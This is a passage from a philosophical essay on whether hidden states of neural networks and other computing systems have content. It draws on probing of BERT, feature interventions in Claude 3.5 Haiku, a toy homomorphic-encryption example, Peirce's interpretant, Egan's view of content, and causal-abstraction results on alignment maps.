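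That shows that a network can keep information its task doesn't need, but it doesn't quite establish that the network makes no use of it. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested this more directly in the same year with the language model BERT. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed from the hidden states the direction the probe relied on, and repeated this until linear probes failed. Then they measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words. How well a probe could decode a property did not reliably predict how much removing the property hurt BERT's performance. The more recent interventions on Chameleon-7B suggest the same.

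If removing a state doesn't change a network's output, this shows that the network can produce the same output without that state on the inputs tested, not that it never uses the state. The network may hold the same information in two places and normally use both, so that removing one copy changes nothing. Removing what linear probes can find may also leave the information in another form.

### Replacing Texas

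The experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin" is strong evidence on the other side. The model's individual units are hard to interpret, so the researchers first trained a substitute for part of it, with about 30 million components called features, most of them inactive on any given prompt. They traced which active features influenced which others when the model processed the Dallas prompt. Besides the group for Texas, they found one for the task of naming a capital and one for saying "Austin". This was only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by changing the original's activations.

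California was one of several replacements. To obtain the others, they used parallel prompts about the state containing Savannah, the territory containing Vancouver, the country containing Shanghai and the empire containing Thessaloniki:

| Replacement for Texas | New answer |
| --- | --- |
| California | Sacramento |
| Georgia | Atlanta |
| British Columbia | Victoria |
| China | Beijing |
| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

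The prompt was still about Dallas in every case. One successful replacement might show only that a certain group of features promotes the word "Sacramento", but five show something closer to Millikan's mapping rule, because the later part of the model treats whatever is in this position as a place and returns its capital. The replacements are also evidence about error, since features for California that are active in response to a question about Dallas misrepresent which state the city is in, and the model gives the answer we would expect from that mistake.

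The rule held less firmly when the replacement wasn't a US state. The researchers had to apply a stronger push in those cases, and suggested that the replacement features fit less naturally into the mechanism this prompt engages. A strong enough push can also put a network into a condition that never arises in normal operation, so the Byzantine case is weaker evidence of ordinary use than the Californian one. Intervening on a finished model also doesn't reveal how it came to work that way. For Dretske and Millikan, then, the experiment shows what the consumer does now, but the claim that this is its function depends on what we know about training.

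### Computing on numbers that nobody can read

In the experiments so far, researchers could at least guess what the hidden states were about. Homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on data without decrypting it, is a much clearer case of a system using states that observers without the key can't read. A customer encrypts some numbers and sends them to a company's server, which computes on them and returns an encrypted result that only the customer can decrypt.

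In a toy example, the calculation is 12 × 13 and the customer's secret key is 1,009. To hide the digit 2, the customer adds a random multiple of the key, here 7 × 1,009, and gets 7,065. The digit 3 becomes 3 + 4 × 1,009 = 4,039. The server then follows the same routine as before, multiplying the two factors with x set to 0, 1 and −1. It finishes with the weighted sum from the first section, which is 55 times the value at 1, plus 45 times the value at −1, minus 99 times the value at 0.

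| Quantity | Number on the server | Remainder on division by 1,009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value at 0 | 28,535,535 | 6 |
| Value at 1 | 28,546,640 | 12 |
| Value at −1 | 28,524,432 | 2 |
| Result | 28,646,675 | 156 |

It works because adding, subtracting or multiplying the numbers does the same to their remainders. For example, (2 + 7 × 1,009) × (3 + 4 × 1,009) is 6 plus a multiple of 1,009. The customer divides the result by the key and keeps the remainder.

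This version is easy to break. Anyone who guesses the two digits can subtract them and find that 1,009 divides both of the remaining numbers. To prevent this, practical schemes add a small random error to each encrypted number. The errors grow during the calculation and would eventually make the result wrong, but in 2009 the cryptographer Craig Gentry showed how to reduce them without decrypting anything, which made calculations of any length possible in principle.

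On the latent-information account, the three large numbers represent 6, 12 and 2, provided we hold the key fixed, as with any encrypted message. If representation requires a usable format, they represent those values for the customer but not for the company.

For a consumer-based theory, the answer depends on which system we have in mind. The server alone correctly multiplies 7,075 by 4,049, and none of its later steps depend on the key. A different key would give another consistent reading. If we divide by 997 instead, the hidden values become 96 and 61, and the result becomes 871, which is the remainder when 96 × 61 is divided by 997. So the consumers inside the server don't single out 6, 12 and 2.

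If the system includes the customer's decryption program, they do. Suppose a fault adds 1,009 to the value at 1. The server's result rises by 55,495 and is therefore not the product of 7,075 and 4,049, but the customer still gets 156. If the fault adds 2 instead, the customer gets 266, the same answer as when the unencrypted triple contained 14 in place of 12. Only the second fault changes the customer's answer, as we would expect if the number represents its remainder. With the key fixed, all three of Harding's conditions are met: the numbers carry the information, the arrangement uses it, and the second fault produces an error.

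Shea's theory gives the same answer if the whole arrangement has the task function of multiplying the customer's numbers. But if the customer chooses a new key each time and the scheme is secure, the numbers on the server have no stable correlation with the hidden digits that anyone could exploit without the key. The arrangement exploits a relation between the digits and the encrypted numbers taken together with the key, so part of the vehicle is on the customer's computer. Dretske's 1988 account doesn't apply directly, because engineers, not learning, produced the arrangement. Its functions depend on what the engineers intended, and a theory meant to explain where meaning originally comes from can't start from someone's intentions.

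Suppose the customer loses the key while the server is still running. Nothing can now exploit the three numbers. If representation requires a decoder that currently exists, the numbers stop representing anything, even though losing the key changes nothing on the server. On a theory that bases functions on history, they can keep their content, just as a damaged gland still has the function of producing a hormone it can no longer produce. Even a customer who keeps the key decrypts only the result and never sees the three numbers, so whatever content the numbers get from use doesn't depend on anyone reading them.

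## Whether interpretation needs an interpreter

In the encryption example, a server and a decryption program produce the answer 156 from numbers that nobody reads. The program only does a division, though people might say that it "interprets" the server's result. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), a founder of the modern study of signs, distinguished what an interpretation produces from the person who interprets.

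### Peirce's interpretant

Peirce held that meaning involves a sign, an object and an interpretant. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce’s Theory of Signs*, a molehill on a lawn is the sign, the mole is its object, and the understanding that the molehill produces is its interpretant. The interpreter is whoever gains that understanding.

One of Peirce's definitions, which *A Perfusion of Signs* quotes, brings in an interpreter from the start, because it has a sign stand "to somebody for something". In 1908 he wrote to the English philosopher Victoria Welby that a sign determines an effect "upon a person". But *Interpreter and Interpretant • Selection 2* (2024) shows that he went on to call those three words "a sop to Cerberus", added "because I despair of making my own broader conception understood". (Cerberus was the guard dog of the Greek underworld, and a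 sop was the cake that kept him quiet.)

Peirce's 1907 example of an officer ordering a squad to "Ground arms!" suggests what the broader conception was. He takes the interpretant to be the slamming down of the musket butts. *The cautionary tale of Peirce's logical interpretant* (Jappy, 2024) reports that he added that the order works better the less thought comes between hearing and acting. But the soldiers understand English, so the example shows only that an interpretant can be an action performed without stopping to think.

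An interpretant does not have to occur either. In a letter to Welby of March 1909 (quoted in Petrilli, 2015, *Sign, Meaning, and Understanding in Victoria Welby and Charles S. Peirce*), Peirce distinguished the effect a sign actually has on an interpreter from the effect it would have on any mind if circumstances let it work fully. He also recognised an "immediate" interpretant, which he described elsewhere that year as the impression a sign "is fit to produce". An unopened letter may still be fit to produce an impression even though it has had no effect on a reader.

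These descriptions still mention minds and impressions. Lalor (1997), in *The Classification of Peirce's Interpretants*, quotes Peirce as saying that his definition does not require an interpretant to be a change in consciousness. Peirce assumed that interpretants are at least similar to such changes because he had no experience of any other kind of interpretant.

The multiplication routine seems to fit the broader conception. The factors determine the triple 6, 12, 2, and through it they determine 156. But a finger, a trigger and a firing pin fit the same description. Peirce would exclude the rifle because he thought that sign, object and interpretant stand in a three-way relation that doesn't reduce to relations between pairs, and in the rifle one thing merely pushes the next. Yet each number in the routine also merely causes the next. The soldiers are presumably different because their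 drill gave them the habit of responding to that order in that way. If so, removing the interpreter from Peirce's account makes training and function more important.

### The regress of interpreters

Someone may still insist that a state means something only if an interpreter takes it to. The main objection is that this leads to a regress:

1. A state has content only if an interpreter takes it to mean something.
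2. To take a state to mean something, an interpreter must be in another state that has content, such as the thought that a lit lamp means an even number.
3. By step 1, that other state has content only if an interpreter takes it to mean something, which requires yet another state, and so on.
4. So either the series never ends, or some state has content that no interpreter gave it and step 1 is false.

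In his early work Peirce accepted an endless series of interpretants. He wrote in 1868 that the meaning of a thought is "altogether something virtual", because it depends on how later thoughts may interpret it, as *Peirce's General Theory of Signs* explains. The series can't stop, because a last sign would have no interpretant and so would not be a sign. The sign before it would then lack a proper interpretant too, and so on back through the whole series. An endless series is consistent, but it is a poor explanation of content, because each state gets its content from the next and nothing explains why any of them has content in the first place.

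Peirce later found a way to end the series. According to Lalor, he decided that the final interpretant of a concept is a habit, meaning a disposition to do certain things in certain circumstances, and that this habit needs no further interpretant. Papineau's example of vervet monkeys, which interpret an alarm call by looking up, ends the series in a similar way.

One could also restrict step 1 to things outside minds. Human thoughts would then have content of their own, while words, maps and hidden states would get theirs from us. This blocks the regress, but only by accepting that some states have content without an interpreter. Someone who takes this view needs a separate reason to think that a brain's states can have such content and a network's cannot.

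In cognitive science, the regress is usually a worry about homunculi. If the brain contains representations, it may seem to need a little person inside to read them, who would need another little person, and so on. The standard reply, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett popularized in the 1970s, is to divide the reader's job among simpler readers, and to keep dividing until each job is so simple that a switch could do it.

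Interpolation, for example, can be divided into steps that require no algebra. To turn 6, 12, 2 into 156, one assistant could halve the difference between two numbers, and another could halve a sum and subtract, without knowing what the results were for. Their jobs can be divided further into operations on single binary digits, each performed by a circuit of a few transistors that nobody supposes understands anything. A typical circuit has two input wires and one output wire, and the output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high.

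The philosopher John Searle objected in 1990 that this still requires a reader, because the wires carry digits only if somebody treats their voltages as digits. Nothing inside the circuit favours reading it as "and" over reading it as "or". If high voltage means 1, it computes "and", since the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage means 0, it computes "or", since the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0.

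The choice of labels matters less once the circuit is connected to the world. Suppose smoke makes one input high, heat makes the other high, and a high output sounds an alarm. We can say that the alarm sounds exactly when there is smoke and heat, or that it stays silent exactly when there is no smoke or no heat. Both sentences describe the same behaviour, so the circuit can respond to fires without anyone choosing between the labels.

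Searle's objection does expose a gap in the standard reply, though. Dividing up the work explains how a machine can get from unreadable numbers to a correct answer without understanding anything along the way, but not why the numbers are about anything. In the alarm, content comes from the connections to smoke, heat and the bell, and a theory of use or function has to specify which connections provide it.

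### Interpreting both ends of a machine

In his 1989 account of computation, the philosopher Robert Cummins separated interpretation from the physical process. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* illustrates the idea with an adding machine. The machine adds if there is a mapping from its physical states to numbers such that entering the state for n and then the state for m causes it to enter the state for n + m.

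In Egan's drawing, which resembles a bridge, physical states on the lower span cause other physical states, while numbers on the upper span are related by addition. The mapping connects the two spans, but it isn't part of the machine and plays no causal role in its operation.

A person using a calculator interprets the digits on the keys and the display, but the process between keypress and display needs no interpreter. The mapping from the calculator's physical states to numbers doesn't seem to need one either, since it is a mathematical function, which exists whether or not anyone has written it down. This means that a great many mappings exist. Hilary Putnam and John Searle both argued that, without limits on the mapping, almost any object would count as running almost any program.

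Even a fixed interpretation of the ends leaves the middle open. Suppose everyone agrees that the inputs to the multiplication routine mean 12 and 13, and that the output means 156. In between, the machine holds three quantities in three registers, or storage places. At least three readings of the registers are consistent with the ends:

| What the registers hold | Numbers | What the last step does |
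| --- | --- | --- |
| The values at 0, 1 and −1 | 6, 12, 2 | Interpolates and puts in ten |
| The coefficients a, b and c | 6, 5, 1 | Puts in ten |
| The product and the values at 1 and −1 | 156, 12, 2 | Copies out the first number |

All these readings work for every pair of factors, because each set of three numbers determines the other sets. In general, we can relabel the middle states in any one-to-one way, provided we redescribe the steps before and after to match. A defender of the latent-information account would want the last reading, since it puts 156 in the middle of the machine.

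The mechanism favours the reading 6, 12, 2. Suppose the old slip occurs, and the second register holds what we would call 14 instead of 12. Only one register has physically changed, and on this reading only one number changes. Two numbers change on each of the other readings, where 6, 5, 1 becomes 6, 6, 2 and 156, 12, 2 becomes 266, 14, 2. So of the three, only the reading 6, 12, 2 gives each register its own number.

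This still doesn't rule out reading the registers as 12, 24, 4, with a last step that halves its result. We could rule that out by appealing to how the machine stores numbers. If it stores a 6 it has computed along the way exactly as it stores a 6 typed on the keyboard, the interpretation of the inputs extends naturally to the registers. We have less evidence of this kind for a language model, because its inputs and outputs are words but its intermediate states are activations, and an interpretation of the words doesn't automatically extend to the activations.

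### Mathematical content and everyday content

Egan accepts that computational explanations need mathematical content, meaning the numbers or other mathematical objects that a mechanism's states stand for. In David Marr's theory of early vision, for example, a filter takes in the light intensity at each point of the retinal image and calculates how quickly the intensity changes from point to point. This helps the rest of the visual system find the edges of objects. The calculation has an exact mathematical description, and the same mechanism could perform it in an auditory system.

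Scientists also say that the filter's states represent light, or that later states represent edges. Egan calls this cognitive content. She argues that it is a useful gloss that connects the mathematics with the ability scientists set out to explain, but that it isn't part of the theory proper.

The argument for this relies partly on an imaginary mechanism called Visua. On Earth, its states vary with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an exact duplicate vary with shadows, which also help the creatures there to see what is where. A textbook for Earth would describe the mechanism as representing edges, and a textbook for the other planet would describe it as representing shadows. A single textbook for both planets would need a new word for what is represented, such as "edgedow". All three textbooks would describe the same mechanism and the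 same mathematical function.

Egan thinks there are limits on what content theorists can assign to a state. The device must use the state in a way that helps with the task, and what the state varies with partly explains why the device succeeds. But where several contents fit, as with the frog's visual signal, Egan thinks no natural relation picks out one. Theorists choose partly by what they want to explain and what their readers will find easy to follow. For states in the middle of a process, they choose mainly to help us keep track of the steps.

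On this view, error is also relative to a task. If a shadow in poor light triggers the state that edges normally trigger, the mechanism may have calculated perfectly and made a mistake only in relation to the task of seeing objects. A malfunction is different, because the mechanism then gets the mathematics wrong too. Likewise, the slip that produces 14 is a mathematical error in the multiplication routine whether the customer is counting eggs or pounds.

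Neural networks are a hard case for Egan. Developers can have a complete mathematical description of a language model, including every connection strength and every operation it performs. Yet Lindsey and colleagues explained something further about Claude 3.5 Haiku when they found the components that seemed to stand for Texas. Egan could reply that the theory proper may describe the model at a higher level, as computing one function from cities to states and another from states to capitals. But those functions are about places. We could replace the places with code numbers, but the table would look arbitrary to anyone who didn't know which number stood for Texas. The mathematical description therefore seems to explain the model's success at geography only when we add how the numbers relate to geography.

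### Cells that respond to faces

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that content does belong to the theory proper in at least one case, a 2017 study of macaque monkeys by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. Chang and Tsao described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for shape (such as the width of the face) and 25 for appearance (such as the colour of the skin). They found that each face-sensitive cell in the monkeys' brains responds as if it multiplied the 50 numbers by its own weights and added the results, an operation called a dot product. Some cells respond mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance.

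Heemskerk argues that both kinds of cell compute the same function, the dot product, so the mathematics can't distinguish them. Location can't either, because both kinds occur in the same brain regions. Chang and Tsao distinguish the cells by what they respond to, and Heemskerk takes this to be the cells' content.

Egan could object that the mathematics does distinguish the cells. In a simplified example, a face is described by just two numbers, 3 for shape and 5 for appearance. A cell with weights 1 and 0 gives 3, and a cell with weights 0 and 1 gives 5. Both compute dot products, but they compute different functions, since one takes the first number and the other takes the second. Heemskerk anticipates this objection and replies that no mathematical principle determines the weights, which researchers can find only by observing how a cell responds to faces. That is true, but it concerns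 how researchers discover the difference between the cells. A better reply is that the mathematics doesn't specify that the first number is about shape, and an explanation of face recognition has to include that.

Egan would include it as a fact about what the cells vary with. Heemskerk thinks content is narrower. Faces usually come with hands, for example, but hands play no part in recognising faces. The content depends on what the cells can pick up from the world and what the rest of the brain can decode from the cells. A neuron might fire 50 times a second for green and 100 for blue, but be connected to other neurons that respond to any rate above 50 as if it were 50. A researcher with an electrode could tell blue from green, but the rest of the brain could not. So the brain sets the limits on content, rather than theorists' convenience.

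This is a strong reply to the idea that only convenience decides between contents. But the face study doesn't fully establish it, because Chang and Tsao mainly showed what researchers can decode. They used the activity of about 200 cells to work out which face a monkey was looking at, and concluded that the brain probably decodes the cells in a similar way. Heemskerk agrees that this needs further testing.

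Heemskerk is less convincing on Egan's further requirement that a change in content be a change in the system itself. Heemskerk counts the system as changed if scientists would have to revise their account of how it does its job. By that standard, Visua and its duplicate are different systems, because the account of one mentions edges and the account of the other mentions shadows. But Egan's point was that they are the same mechanism in different surroundings, and a broader definition of "system" doesn't refute that.

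The two views are closer than they first appear. Heemskerk says the cells represent a precisely defined kind of shape, and that calling them representations of faces is merely a gloss. Applied to language models, this view would make "Texas" a provisional label for those components until researchers established what the later layers can extract from them.

### What representational talk is for

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, suggests that we can explain why scientists talk about representations without first settling what a representation is. If you found a computer on a beach, you would probably try reading its inputs and outputs as numbers or truth values, guess what function it computed, and then look inside for parts that could carry out the steps. Thinking of the parts as representing numbers helps you use arithmetic as a model of the machine.

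The Antikythera mechanism is an ancient Greek device with gears that calculated the movements of the sun and moon. Researchers have modelled a pin-and-slot part inside it as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion. Treating the part as a representation serves its purpose if it leads to an accurate account of how the gears work.

Scientists can also be wrong about what represents what. The activity of cells in a mouse's hippocampus varies with the animal's location and with the direction it intends to turn. But it varies with the intended direction only because mice tend to move to one side when preparing to turn. Location therefore gives the better model, and Richmond concludes that we should describe the cells as representing location. When a cell's activity doesn't match the mouse's location, calling this a misrepresentation marks it as a departure from the pattern the model is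 meant to explain.

Egan thinks talk of everyday content mainly helps to present a theory and connect it with what people wanted to know. Richmond thinks it also helps scientists find the theory. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku support Richmond. Thinking of certain components as standing for Texas gave the researchers a reason to try replacing them and a way to predict the new answers.

But success of this kind doesn't show that a state had content before anyone modelled it. Richmond states that the account would fail as a definition of representation, because structures from very many domains can serve as models of any one system. Two people's hippocampuses work in similar ways, so either could serve as a model of the other, but neither represents the other.

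### Three claims about readers

People who say that a hidden state means nothing until somebody interprets it may be making any of three claims.

The weakest version of the claim that interpretation needs an interpreter is that nothing is read without a reader. This is true by definition if reading involves understanding, but a machine could still turn 6, 12, 2 into 156 with nobody in the room.

Another claim is that nothing is readable without a possible reader. This is also true by definition, but it is uninformative until we specify the reader. For example, with a suitable key, a reader could get any four-letter message from the ciphertext IFXZ. Once we specify the reader, a state's readability doesn't depend on whether that reader ever sees it or even exists. Peirce's immediate interpretant, the impression that a sign is fit to produce, also allows for signs that nobody has read.

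The claim that nothing has content without a reader is much stronger, and it doesn't follow from either of the others. *05 Peirce Theory Semiosis* (2023) quotes an early draft in which Peirce says something similar about simple feelings, that a feeling "can have no meaning which it is not considered to have". Applied to all content, the claim leads to the regress, because the reader's own states would need readers. Egan's view gives some support to a more limited claim, that the everyday content of a state depends partly on theorists' interests. But Egan argues for this mainly with examples from the science of vision and movement, so anyone who uses the argument to deny that a network's hidden states have everyday content of their own must also deny it of the states of the visual system that let us see the edge of a table.

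## How far a hidden state may be re-described before the claim becomes empty

The three registers of the multiplication routine had several consistent readings. Neural network researchers deliberately re-describe hidden states in this way. The individual numbers in a network often seem meaningless, but under another description they may turn out to be the variables of a simple algorithm. If a state has the content of the variable whose role it plays, its content depends on how much re-description we allow.

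### When a network carries out an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it takes for a detailed system to carry out a simpler algorithm. Geiger and colleagues begin with causal models, which are sets of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. Computer programs and neural networks are causal models, and so is the earlier circuit that compares two shapes and two faces. The circuit's four inputs are each 0 or 1, and we can call its switches B₁ (for the shapes) and B₂ (for the faces).

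An interchange intervention gives a variable the value it would have had on a different input. Suppose the base input has matching shapes and matching faces. Both switches are 1, so they agree and the output is 1. In the source input, neither pair matches, so both switches are 0 and the output is again 1. If we then run the base input but give B₂ its value from the source, the output becomes 0. This is the correct answer for matching shapes and different faces, although neither input alone produces it.

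Let L be a detailed system and H an algorithm. H is a constructive abstraction of L if

1. each variable of H has its own group of variables in L (the groups don't overlap, and L may have variables left over),
2. a fixed rule converts the values in each group into a value of the corresponding variable in H, and
3. intervening on L and then converting the result gives the same values as converting the intervention and performing it on H.

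In symbols, the third condition is τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)), where τ converts values and ω converts interventions.

### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that meets these conditions. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shapes, x₃ and x₄ the faces, and ReLU(n) the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer is

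h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

The second is

k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄,

and the output is

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄).

An output of 0 means that the pairs agree, and a positive output means that they don't.

| Shapes | Faces | h₁ to h₄ | k₁ to k₄ | Sum before the last ReLU | y |
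| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 |

(With inputs of 0 and 1, k₁ + k₂ would be enough. The subtraction matters when mismatches differ in size. If the shapes differ by 3 and the faces by 2, then k₁ + k₂ is 1, and subtracting 0.99 × 5 brings the output back to 0.)

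We can map the network onto the circuit by having h₁ and h₂ together correspond to B₁, which is 1 when they are equal, and h₃ and h₄ correspond to B₂ in the same way. The second layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit. In the earlier interchange, the base input is the first row of the table and the source is the last. Copying h₃ and h₄ from the source makes h₁ to h₄ equal 0, 0, 1, 0, and the output is 0.01, so the network's answer changes to "the pairs disagree", as the circuit's does. They match on every other interchange too. Geiger and colleagues find it natural to say that the network's parts inherit their content from the circuit, so h₃ and h₄ together represent whether the faces match.

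For large networks, researchers test a sample of interchanges. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of interchanges in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

### Variables spread over several units

Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own unit. Let a be 1 if the first pair matches and b be 1 if the second does, and suppose that one unit of a network holds a − b and another holds a + b. On a base input with a = 1 and b = 0, the units hold 1 and 1. On a source input with a = 0 and b = 1, they hold −1 and 1. An experimenter who wants to import only a from the source needs the units to hold 0 and 0. Copying the first unit changes both a and b, and copying the second changes neither. The experimenter can instead convert the two numbers into a and b, replace a, and convert back.

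The conversion is an alignment map, a one-to-one function that re-describes a hidden state as a new list of numbers from which the old one can be recovered. Geiger and colleagues call the re-description a translation. In this example, the map rotates the state by 45 degrees and changes its scale. Geiger and others trained a network to compare two pairs and found no constructive abstraction in its original units, but the circuit with B₁ and B₂ fitted after they rotated one hidden layer.

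The researchers found the rotation with a method called distributed alignment search. They decided in advance how many of the new numbers each variable would get. They then adjusted the rotation step by step, much as one trains a network, until interchanges of the new numbers produced the algorithm's answers. They measured the accuracy on interchanges they hadn't used for training.

### A circuit with a missing variable

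A second circuit from Geiger and colleagues gives the same answers as the first but works differently. Switch D₁ is 1 if the shapes match. Switch D₂ is 1 if the two pairs agree, and it gets this directly from the four inputs. The output copies D₂. No switch indicates whether the faces match, but the other two determine it:

| D₁: the shapes match | D₂: the pairs agree | So the faces match |
| --- | --- | --- |
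| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

A one-to-one map can therefore replace D₂ with the last column, which turns the second circuit into the first. Does the second circuit represent whether the faces match?

The pair of switches carries the information, but no fixed setting of D₂ makes the circuit behave as if the faces differed, because the right setting depends on the shapes. An experimenter would have to rewire D₂ to be 1 whenever the shapes differ. Even the content "the shapes match" has no straightforward vehicle. Flipping D₁, which seems designed to carry it, has no effect on the output. To get the expected effect, an experimenter must hold D₁ at 0 and rewire D₂ to be 1 when the faces differ.

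Geiger and colleagues conclude from the case of the shapes that the vehicle can't simply be a set of states. They suggest thinking of it as the operation that makes the circuit represent the content. If the shapes already match, performing the operation for "the shapes match" doesn't change the circuit's behaviour, and in that sense the circuit was already representing that they match.

This use of the word is coherent but weak. The operation replaces part of the circuit's machinery, so its success depends partly on what the experimenter installed. Nothing in the original circuit reads D₁ and D₂ together, so "the faces match" would not be among the circuit's contents on a theory that bases content on consumers. Faults are another reason to prefer the original description. If D₁ flips by accident, only one switch has changed, but the translated description implies two errors, one about the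 shapes and one about the faces, that happen to cancel out.

### Rocks and walls

Philosophers have worried about excessive re-description since long before anyone applied it to language models. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of abstract machine that moves from state to state according to a table. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument:

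1. A rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because it is exposed to changing radiation and gravity.
2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven minutes, and call the rock's states in those minutes s₁ to s₇.
3. Take an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Let A correspond to "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B to "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
4. The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton's table requires, and the same trick works for any other table.

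In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (2002) similarly claims that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. Shagrir points out that such claims would give a rock and a human being the same functional organisation.

Chalmers replies that implementing an automaton requires more than going through the right sequence once. The system would have to move from state A to state B however it got into A and whatever was happening nearby. The rock doesn't meet this condition, since slightly different surroundings would have put it in a different state. Putnam's construction also leaves out states in the table that didn't come up during those seven minutes.

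But Chalmers also found that this reply isn't enough. If the object has a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it, it does implement every automaton that takes no input. A system that already gives the right outputs implements an automaton with inputs if it also has a dial and a record of all the inputs so far. With those additions, a machine that always prints 0 would also implement an elaborate test for prime numbers, provided the test always ends by printing 0.

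His remedy is to require that the algorithm's state consist of several components, each corresponding to a distinct physical region of the system, and that these regions affect one another as the algorithm specifies. This requirement is much harder for a rock to satisfy. Searle accepts that a tighter definition could probably rule out the wall, but he thinks it would not affect his main point that physical states count as symbols only relative to an observer.

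Causal abstraction keeps Chalmers's requirement that parts interact. But the two safeguards against Putnam's argument are weaker in a network than they look. An alignment map lets parts share regions, and a language model's hidden states almost always determine the whole prompt, so they are a record of the inputs.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how weak they are. Take any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

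- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer.
- Every possible answer is still obtainable from every layer, given a suitable hidden state.
- The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit left over in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

Then some alignment map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network for all interventions whose values would arise from actual inputs or from earlier interventions of the same kind.

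The comparison of shapes and faces shows roughly how the proof works. Its sixteen possible inputs can be numbered from 1 to 16. Since the hidden state determines the input, a map can re-describe that state as three numbers, each identifying the whole input. The state for input 5 becomes 5, 5, 5. The first number plays the role of B₁, the second plays the role of B₂ and the third is left over. Each of the first two is enough to look up whether its corresponding pair matches.

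Now replace the second number with the one from input 12. The result is 5, 12, 5, which no input produces. The map has to convert this back into a hidden state, but nothing so far determines which one, so we can choose a state from which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give for the shapes of input 5 and the faces of input 12. There are always enough unused states to do this for every combination.

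So the map must have the algorithm's answers built into it. It resembles the key that turned the ciphertext IFXZ into any chosen message, except that it must work for many states at once. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting because it relies on complete knowledge of the network and all its hidden states.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but are still inclined to say that the network carries out the algorithm. An experimenter with the right map can control the network exactly as the algorithm specifies, one variable at a time, and they think that is enough for carrying out an algorithm in a minimal sense. Their only reservation is that not every such claim explains much. I think this standard is too weak if the algorithm is also supposed to determine the content of hidden states. The same state would then have a different content for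 every algorithm with the same outputs, and none of these contents would be more correct than the others.

### Networks that cannot do the task

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained three kinds of map. The simplest left the hidden state unchanged and picked out individual units. The second was linear (in practice a rotation or reflection), and the third was a reversible neural network, which can bend the space of hidden states.

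They first used three-layer networks that had learned to detect whether two pairs agree. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that checks each pair separately fell sharply at the third layer, as in earlier research. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect at every layer. The variables therefore appeared easier to find in early layers only when the maps were linear. On untrained networks with random connections, the most complex maps still scored over 80 per cent.

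Their second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's single internal variable records whether the two names reappear in the same order or in reverse. The researchers tested the algorithm on Pythia, a family of language models, using models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models that had random parameters with 100 per cent accuracy. They also aligned it with the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task, although less accurately than before training.

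These results go beyond the theorem, whose fifth assumption is that the network solves the task. The assumption is there because an alignment map can't change an ordinary run. Converting a hidden state and then converting it straight back leaves it unchanged, so a network that fails the task still gives its usual wrong answer. But interchange accuracy is measured after numbers from two different inputs have been combined. Such combinations are mostly new to the network, and the map can send them to states that happen to produce the right answer. A model can therefore fail on nearly every sentence and still have 100 per cent interchange accuracy.

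Comparing maps over the course of training is more informative. The largest Pythia model began to solve the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start of training, but maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task. Training seems to have put the variable into a form that can be recovered with a simple map.

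One test is to compare a trained network with an untrained copy, as the Othello researchers did with their probes. If a map works equally well on both, its success isn't evidence of anything the network has learned. If a simple map works only on the trained network, training must have contributed something. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that linear maps track something real, but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of the task.

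### Linear maps

The most popular restriction is to allow only linear maps, which have much less room to store an algorithm's answers. But some networks keep information in forms that a linear map would miss. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of a hidden state gives the symbol and the state's order of magnitude gives the symbol's position. A linear map can't separate the symbol from its position.

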